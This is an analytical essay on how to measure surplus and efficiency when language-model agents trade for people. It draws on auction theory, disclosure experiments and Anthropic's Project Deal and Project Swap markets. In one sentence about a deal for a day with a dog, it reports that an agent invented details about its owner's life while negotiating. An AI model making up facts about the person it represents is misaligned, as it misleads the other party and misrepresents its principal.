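The result also depends on a rule that Gode and Sunder described as a simplification. After every deal, their software deleted all open bids and asks, so everyone had to quote again. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, repeated the experiment with 200 traders and 500 runs. Average efficiency was 91.0% with that rule and 49.7% when each trader could quote only once. Random pairing would reach about 67% in a market like theirs. Zero-intelligence traders can therefore do much better or much worse than random pairing depending on the auction design, so a baseline from one design is of little use for judging results from another.

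Random traders do worse on prices than on efficiency. According to Cliff and Bruten's *Zero is Not Enough*, random traders' average price can differ considerably from the competitive price when supply and demand are not mirror images. Gjerstad and Shachat add that individual prices never converge, and they report a median standard deviation of prices of 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. Neither finding contradicts the high efficiency, because price cancels out of total surplus. Prices do affect who gets the surplus, however, and a trader with a low reservation price may do well or badly by luck.

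Cleverer traders can also make a market worse. Niu and Parsons describe a 1990 tournament in which 30 trading programs competed for prizes. The winner stayed out of the bidding until a bid and an ask were close, then took the deal. It earned the most against a mixture of rivals. In later experiments, where successful programs became more common, efficiency fell once most traders were using this strategy, because it relies on other traders to make offers. The GPT-5.4 agents in Struski and colleagues' market had a similar problem, with nearly all of them waiting for someone else to concede.

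Direct comparisons between language-model agents and zero-intelligence traders seem to be rare. Struski and colleagues compare their agents with Smith's human traders from 1962, whose prices settled closer to the competitive level than those of any model. *TradeFM* (2026) uses a zero-intelligence baseline, but its model imitates the flow of orders on financial markets, and the paper compares statistical patterns instead of surplus. A direct comparison would be easy to make, since random traders take very little computation and Struski and colleagues have released their software. It would show whether GPT-5.4 mini's 87% reflects good trading or mostly the auction's design.

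### What private information costs

The usual ceiling on surplus is the optimal assignment, which gives the items to the people who value them most. Finding it requires everyone's true reservation price, but self-interested traders have reason to hide theirs. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, traces the resulting limit to Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's 1983 theorem.

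The theorem concerns one buyer and one seller who each know only their own reservation price, where the buyer's possible values overlap with the seller's possible costs. If both take part willingly and act in their own interest, and no outsider adds money, then no trading procedure, including sealed bids and haggling over many rounds, can guarantee every worthwhile deal.

The size of the loss depends on the possible values and costs. Suppose both are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile deal happened, the average gain would be 1/6, as in the random pairs above. The best procedure that the theorem allows closes a deal only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. A gap of size *d* has a probability density of 1 − *d*, so the average gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1:

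(1/2 − 1/3) − (1/32 − 1/192) = 1/6 − 5/192 = 9/64

Dividing 9/64 by 1/6 gives 27/32, or about 84%. (The random-pairing figure in *Artificial Institutions* is also 84.4%, but this is a coincidence.) The limit on the number of deals is much lower. The gap is above zero half the time and at least 1/4 only 9/32 of the time, so only 56% of the worthwhile deals take place, and the ones that don't are those with the least to gain.

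Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, also in 1983, studied a simple procedure that reaches this limit. Each side writes down one price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. On a scale from $0 to $100, two traders who each respond as well as possible to the other can use these rules:

buyer's bid = ⅔ × value + $8.33

seller's ask = ⅔ × cost + $25

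A buyer with a value of $85 bids $65, a seller with a cost of $45 asks $55, and they trade at $60. If the buyer's value is $55, they bid $45 and there is no deal, although a trade would have produced a surplus of $10. Neither has made a mistake. A buyer who bid closer to their value would win a few more deals with a small surplus but pay more in all the deals with a large one.

### Which ceiling is fair

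The private-information limit is the fair ceiling for two self-interested agents who bargain alone and do not know each other's reservation price. In the uniform case, a pair that realizes 80% of the possible gains has achieved about 95% of the most that any procedure could. Scoring the pair against the full gains would penalize the agents for a loss that no amount of skill could avoid.

The optimal assignment is a fairer baseline for a market with many traders and a central auction, because competition removes most of the problem of private information. Aldridge describes a procedure by the economist Preston McAfee that makes honesty each trader's best policy and gives up at most one deal, the least valuable one. In the example market, it would set the price at $5.50, the midpoint between the buyer's $4 and the seller's $7 in the pair that does not trade. All three efficient pairs would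 accept that price, so the surplus would be the full $15. If the last seller's cost were $9, the midpoint would be $6.50. The $6 buyer would not pay that, so the procedure would drop the third deal and produce $14. Private information therefore does not justify an outcome of $12 in such a market.

The optimal assignment is also still the right baseline for measuring what the principals lost, whatever the cause. To judge whether a different trading rule would help, a platform needs to know the whole gap between the optimal surplus and the surplus achieved.

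Agents can beat the private-information limit if they pursue their own side's interest less hard than the theorem assumes. Bergemann and colleagues mention the theorem as background to their finding that even their strongest agents left some gains unrealized. The method above, applied to the price ranges of the hair dryer in their benchmark, gives a limit of about 92% of the surplus, from about 71% of the worthwhile deals. This is only a rough comparison, because the benchmark fixed the proportion of worthwhile cases and did not tell agents the odds. Still, their models closed between 86% and 98% of the worthwhile deals across all items, more than traders would if they held out for as much as they could get. This was good for total surplus but left some of the principals worse off.

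### When agents know each other's values

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models in *Who Should Know What?* and found that full disclosure often lowered total surplus, even though disclosure should help if hidden information causes the loss. Two traders who know both reservation prices can see at once whether a deal makes sense, and the theorem no longer applies.

Each auction has three buyers and three sellers with one item each, and all six agents run on the same model. The agents simultaneously submit one price each and cannot change it. The software ranks bids from highest to lowest and asks from lowest to highest, then pairs them in that order. A pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask, and the auction stops at the first pair that doesn't trade.

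The researchers ran the same 30 markets but varied how much information the agents had. In one version, agents learned the order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs. In another, they learned the exact figures. The table shows the percentage of the largest possible surplus that five of the models achieved.

| Model | Order only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
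| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Nine of the ten models did worse with exact figures. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The agents lost surplus because they asked for too much, not because they chose the wrong partners. Erdogan and colleagues calculated how much surplus the pairs would have produced if every worthwhile pair had traded regardless of the prices submitted. That figure was above 99% for every model, with either kind of information. With exact figures, sellers in every model's markets asked for prices further above their costs, and buyers in all but Gemini 3.7 Flash's markets bid further below their values.

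For example, suppose the $10 buyer and the $1 seller from the example market know only that they are the keenest traders. The buyer might bid $7 and the seller might ask $4, and they would trade at $5.50. Now suppose each also knows the other's limit. The buyer bids $3, which looks generous to a seller who would accept $1, and the seller asks for $8 because the buyer would pay $10. Both prices are reasonable guesses about what the other could accept, but the deal fails and $9 of surplus is lost. If theirs are the highest bid and the lowest ask, nobody else trades either.

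Knowing the values does not tell the agents which price to choose. If both name $5.50, neither can do better by changing its price alone, and the same is true at $2 or $9. In a single simultaneous round, they have no way to settle on one of these prices. A program that always stated its true reservation price would reach 100% under these auction rules, so all the losses come from bargaining for a larger share.

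This also explains why exact figures did the most harm where there was the most to divide. In markets where even the least valuable efficient deal had a wide margin, nine models completed fewer deals with exact figures, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed the same number. Where that margin was narrow, several models, including GPT-6 Sol, completed more, because with little to divide, the figures mainly helped them find a price both sides could accept.

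Full disclosure also lowered surplus in auctions between different models, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points in all six combinations tested. These effects may differ in size elsewhere, because all models ran at low reasoning effort and the researchers selected the 30 markets for their structure. The published margins of error also do not cover variation between repeated runs of the same market.

More rounds can repair much of the damage. In one-on-one bargaining over a single item, Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal by 4 × the buyer's surplus share × the seller's, which is 1 for an even split, and scored failed negotiations zero. With six messages per negotiation, exact figures improved the average score of seven models. GPT-5.1 was not among them. With four messages, its agreement rate rose from 70% to 93%, but its deals became less even. Their average score fell from 0.84 to 0.24, roughly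 the difference between a 70–30 split and a 94–6 split.

Exact figures were more useful when good deals were hard to find. In a test where two agents exchanged ten kinds of goods, exact figures raised total gains for nine of the ten models, and GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. With only two kinds of goods, GPT-5.1's gains fell from 97.2% to 88.4%.

It also matters who receives the information. In a test with two kinds of goods and four models, a third copy of the model mediated, with instructions to maximize the two agents' total gains. It proposed one exchange, which both had to accept. When the mediator had the exact values, it came close to the maximum. Agents who had the same values and bargained directly did worse than they did with rankings alone. With less information, direct bargaining did better than mediation, because the agents could learn about each other's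 preferences as they talked.

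## Two markets with real people: Project Deal and Project Swap

Researchers assign values to simulated principals, but they have to ask real people for theirs. People may not know what they would pay for something, or may name a price with the coming negotiation in mind.

Economists who design procedures for exchanging goods face the same difficulty. Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura (2026), in *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler*, point out that even when reporting preferences truthfully is the best strategy, people may misunderstand this, find it hard to report their preferences, or fall back on simple heuristics. They compared four procedures that would all have produced the same allocation if everyone had reported truthfully. The procedure in which people made a series of simple stop-or-continue choices was significantly more efficient than the others.

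A wrong interview answer can mislead both the agent that bargains from it and an evaluator who uses the same interview. Suppose a seller would accept $20 but tells the interviewer $30. If the item sells for $35, the seller gains $15, but the evaluator records $5. If the only interested buyer would pay at most $25, the agent refuses to sell, and the evaluator counts the refusal as correct even though the two people missed a gain of $5. Detecting such errors requires evidence about people's preferences that the agents did not have.

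### A week of trading at Anthropic

For Project Deal, Anthropic recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person's answers went into their agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting anyone. Afterward, the participants met to hand over the goods.

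Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In Runs B and C, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only the deals in Run A took effect, and participants learned this after they had filled out a survey about all four runs.

Run A produced 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, with a total value of just over $4,000, or about $22 per deal. Each participant received a gift card worth $100, minus what their agent had spent and plus what it had earned. Since each purchase was another participant's sale, these adjustments cancel out, and the cards would have totaled $6,900 however much the agents traded.

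In an ordinary market, a completed sale is some evidence that both sides preferred it to no deal, because either could have refused. In Project Deal, agents decided whether to accept, with only a short interview to guide them, so a completed deal shows that two agents considered it acceptable.

Anthropic's article does not estimate total surplus. Its closest measure, in a footnote, is the fraction of the gap between a seller's asking price and minimum price that the agent captured. If a seller asks $60, would accept $40 and gets $50, the fraction is 50%. The seller's share of the surplus also depends on the most the buyer would have paid. In this example, the seller kept 67% of the surplus if that was $55 ($10 of $15), but only 17% if it was $100 ($10 of $60).

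Sellers' stated minimums would allow a rough estimate of producer surplus. Consumer surplus is harder to estimate because the interviews asked what people would pay before anyone had seen the listings. Someone who wanted a bicycle, for example, had not said how much they would pay for a particular broken one.

One agent advertised that it had up to $100 to spend on a bike, then paid $65 for a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repairs. If $100 is treated as the buyer's reservation price, the buyer gained $35. But $100 was also the budget Anthropic gave every participant, so it may be the most the buyer could spend rather than what the bike was worth to them.

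### Transfers and extra deals

Opus agents did better than Haiku agents in three ways. The price effects come from comparing sales of the same item in different runs.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | Contribution to total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | None, because the buyer pays it |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | None, because the seller loses it |
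| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | Depends on whether the deals are new and on what the items are worth |

The price effects are transfers between buyers and sellers. In another run, with Haiku as the selling agent, the same seller sold the folding bike to the same buyer for $38, saving the buyer $27 at the seller's expense. If everyone switched from Haiku to Opus, the two effects would nearly cancel, raising prices by about 23 cents. Yet each participant has a reason to want the stronger model, because the individual effects are large relative to the average price of $20.05 and the median of $12.

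Anthropic acknowledges that Opus agents may also have found better opportunities, in which case the estimates overstate their bargaining skill. Comparing raw averages makes the problem worse. Deals between an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer averaged $24.18, and deals between two Opus agents averaged $18.63. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that a buyer saves on the same item by having Opus, so differences in the items sold probably explain much of it.

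Opus users' two extra deals each could have added to total surplus, but only if they did not replace deals that Haiku users would have made. The published figures allow a rough check. About half of the participants in a mixed run had Haiku, and each deal involves two people, so if no one else had made the deals Haiku users missed, a mixed run would have had about 36 fewer deals than an all-Opus run. Anthropic's price analysis covers 782 deals across the four runs, so the three runs other than Run A averaged 199, more than Run A's 186. For both mixed runs to have had 36 fewer deals than Run A, Run D would have needed 296, although it had the same design as Run A.

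Opus agents more likely took many of their extra deals from Haiku users. Four runs are too few to be sure, and nobody measured whether the goods went to people who valued them more. The evidence that Opus sold more of the available goods is also weaker. Listing an item with an Opus agent raised its chance of selling by 6.6 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 significance threshold.

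### What the participants noticed

The survey asked participants to rank the bundles of goods their agents had bought and sold in the four runs. Twenty-eight respondents had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred the result of their Opus run and 11 preferred that of their Haiku run. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as the midpoint, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06.

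Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. The ranking is weak evidence for this, because a 17–11 split is compatible with both no preference and a real preference for Opus. With 28 people, only a split of 20–8 or wider would have been statistically significant. If 60% of people truly preferred what Opus got them, a sample of 28 would produce a split that wide only about 15% of the time.

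The fairness averages are hard to interpret too. If half of the deals were extremely unfair to one side and half to the other, the average would still be 4. Participants also had no way to know the other side's limit, so a price of $65 for the bike would look as reasonable to them as $38. They may have noticed nothing because they had little information to judge by, which would support Anthropic's concern that people could lose out without realizing it.

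Forty-six percent of participants said they would pay for a similar service. This suggests that many of them valued the experience, but it does not measure their gains, because they named no amount and did not have to pay. They may also have valued the novelty of the experiment or getting rid of unwanted things without writing the listings.

### The second snowboard

One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The purchase added one to the deal count and its full price to the transaction value. Anthropic remarks that the agent had arrived at an accurate model of his preferences. It had evidently guessed what kind of snowboard he liked, but it had no information that he didn't need another.

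Suppose the seller would have accepted $40, the price was $60, and a first snowboard would be worth $80 to the buyer. An evaluator who used the $80 value would record a total surplus of $40. But if the buyer already owned a snowboard and a second is worth only $10 to him, he lost $50 and the seller gained $20, so the deal reduced total surplus by $30.

For other deals, transaction value can understate the benefit to the people involved. One employee offered a free day with her dog, and another employee's agent accepted after a long exchange in which an agent invented details about its owner's life. The two people and the dog met as agreed. Because the price was zero, the deal added nothing to the transaction value, though both people may have enjoyed it more than most of the purchases.

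Another participant told her agent that it could buy a gift for itself, and it paid $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. Her limit was $5, but it is unclear what the resulting $2 of consumer surplus would measure, because she did not want the balls and whatever she gained came from seeing what Claude would choose.

### Ranking books instead of pricing them

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled sequel to Project Deal, with a separate record of what people wanted. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading. Their agents then pitched books and negotiated exchanges with one another to get everyone a summer read they would enjoy.

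Participants also ranked ten books, and each agent ranked the same books based on the chat. Anthropic checked how often the two rankings put a pair of books in the same order. They agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the average agent still got nearly two in five pairs wrong.

Errors of this size can undo many of the benefits of trade. Suppose two agents consider swapping their principals' books. Each agent is right about its principal's preference 61% of the time, and the swap is as likely to help each person as to hurt them. If both agents approve, there is about a 37% chance (0.61 × 0.61) that both people prefer their new book, a 48% chance that one gains and the other loses, and a 15% chance that both lose. If the agents guessed at random, both people would gain 25% of the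 time.

The participants probably fared better than this. They had brought books they wanted to give away, so many may have been happy with almost any exchange. Agents also tend to make more mistakes between books that a person likes about equally, and those mistakes matter little. A ranking gives the order of the books but not how much more the person likes one than another, so it can't be used to measure how much a mistake matters or be converted into dollars of surplus.

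### Poor information and poor trading

Agents can fail to get people the books they want because they misunderstand those people or because they trade badly. Anthropic found that its agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their participants. The two problems need different remedies, since a better trading procedure does little to help an agent that is pursuing the wrong book.

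An invented example with three readers shows how to tell the two causes apart. Ana has a thriller, Ben has a history and Cleo has a novel. They rank the three books as follows:

- Ana: history, thriller, novel
- Ben: novel, history, thriller
- Cleo: thriller, novel, history

Top trading cycles, described in *Minimally rational reallocation of objects* (Ekici and Yenmez, 2026), is a standard procedure for finding the best exchange. Each person points to the owner of their favorite remaining object. Whenever the pointing forms a closed loop, the people in it trade and leave, and the others repeat the process. Nobody ends up with something they like less than what they brought, and nobody can gain by misstating their preferences. Here, Ana points to Ben, Ben to Cleo and Cleo to Ana, so all three get the book they most want.

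The table gives each person two points for their first choice, one for their second and none for their third.

| Exchange | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Best exchange, with correct rankings | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Correct rankings, but agents consider only swaps that benefit both sides at once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Best exchange according to the agents, but Cleo's agent thinks she likes history best | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

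The last two outcomes have the same total for different reasons. In the third row, the agents have everyone's preferences right but can't arrange what everyone wants, because any swap between two people would leave one of them worse off. In the fourth, the agents have mistaken preferences. Ben and Cleo make the swap that would be right if those preferences were correct, and Cleo gets the book she likes least.

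An evaluator can separate the losses by calculating the best exchange twice, once from people's own rankings and once from the agents' guesses, and scoring both by people's own rankings. The difference between the two scores is the loss from poor information. The difference between the second score and the actual outcome's score is the loss from trading. In the third row, the entire loss of three points comes from trading, and in the fourth, it comes entirely from information. The loss from trading can be negative, because when the agents guess wrong, failing to complete an exchange may save someone from getting a book they like less.

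The agents in the third row could still reach the best outcome through two swaps if one of them accepted a temporary loss. Ana's agent could trade Cleo the thriller for the novel, which Ana likes least, and then trade Ben the novel for the history. An audit that checked each deal for individual rationality would flag the first swap, even though it leads to the best outcome. In a market with resale, it is therefore fairer to compare what people bring with what they finally take home.

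Scoring with these points also assumes that moving from third choice to second matters as much as moving from second to first, and that each move matters equally to everyone.

### Does it matter what people tell their agents?

After the live exchange, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Project Deal had similar results. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for their items, but they had asked for about $26 more in their interviews, and the difference was not statistically significant once Anthropic accounted for this. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more than others, which was also not significant.

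The Project Deal estimates are too imprecise to show that tone makes no difference. The p-value for aggressive buyers implies a 95% interval from paying about $3.30 less per item to paying about $4.50 more, which includes the $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus. For aggressive sellers' chances of making a sale, the implied interval is from about 8 percentage points lower to 18 higher.

*Agentic Interactions* (2026), from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, found that people's instructions played a large role in outcomes. Participants in this experimental marketplace wrote the instructions for buying and selling agents. The outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained in person in the same setting.

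To find out why, the researchers matched agents with many different counterparts. If one person's agent does well against nearly everyone, that person's instructions are probably the reason. Who wrote the instructions mattered as much as the information or code the agents shared, and often more. The writers' gender and personality helped predict the results even though the agents knew neither, and some patterns were the reverse of those between people. *Agentic Interactions* calls the ability to get an agent to pursue one's actual goals "machine fluency" and finds that it varies considerably from person to person.

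The two studies varied different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed everyone and the answers went into a common format, which may have evened out differences in how well people write instructions. Anthropic then compared people who had asked for an aggressive style with people who had not. The Booth participants wrote the instructions themselves, so any important detail they forgot never reached the agent. Interviews might protect people who are bad at instructing agents, although neither study tested this directly.

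Not everyone wants the best possible price, either. One Project Deal participant wanted his colleagues to think he was nice, not a haggler, and hoped to help others take up hobbies. If his agent sold something for $5 less than it could have, producer surplus would fall by $5, but he might be pleased. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people seemed to trade by unwritten fairness rules, and that language models differed substantially from people in how they traded and which opportunities they passed up. It recommends evaluating deal rates and surplus together with how agents bargain and how well they reflect people's values.

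### Colleagues with gift cards

The participants in both markets were Anthropic employees, and those in Project Deal had volunteered. They would see one another at work afterward, so they had reason to describe their belongings honestly and hand them over as promised. Anthropic also notes that it did not make Project Deal especially competitive or adversarial. The smooth exchange of goods is therefore little evidence about markets between strangers, where agents might face sellers who lie about what they have.

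Small stakes make it less surprising that people overlooked their losses. Opus changed prices by about 12% to 13% of the average, or around $2.50 on a $20 item. On a $20,000 car, the same percentage would be about $2,500, and a buyer would have much more reason to compare prices or question the agent's work. The buyer might still miss a loss, because they would not know the seller's minimum.

The $100 budgets may have inflated the trade figures. Participants kept any money they didn't spend, so a purchase did cost them something, but people may spend a gift more freely than their wages. If so, their stated limits would overstate what they would pay with their own money, and surplus estimates based on those limits would be too high. On the other hand, some sellers mainly wanted to clear out their closets and might have given their things away. Surplus estimates based on their stated minimums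 would then be too low.

The rankings in Project Swap avoid prices, but they record what people expected to like. People had no incentive to order their sixth and seventh books carefully, so carelessness may explain some of the mismatch between them and their agents. Re-running the trading floors dozens of times makes the comparison between models more precise, but it reuses the same participants and the same five-minute chats, so it can't show how agents would do for other people. A later survey could ask participants whether they finished the book they took home and whether they liked it more than the one they gave away.
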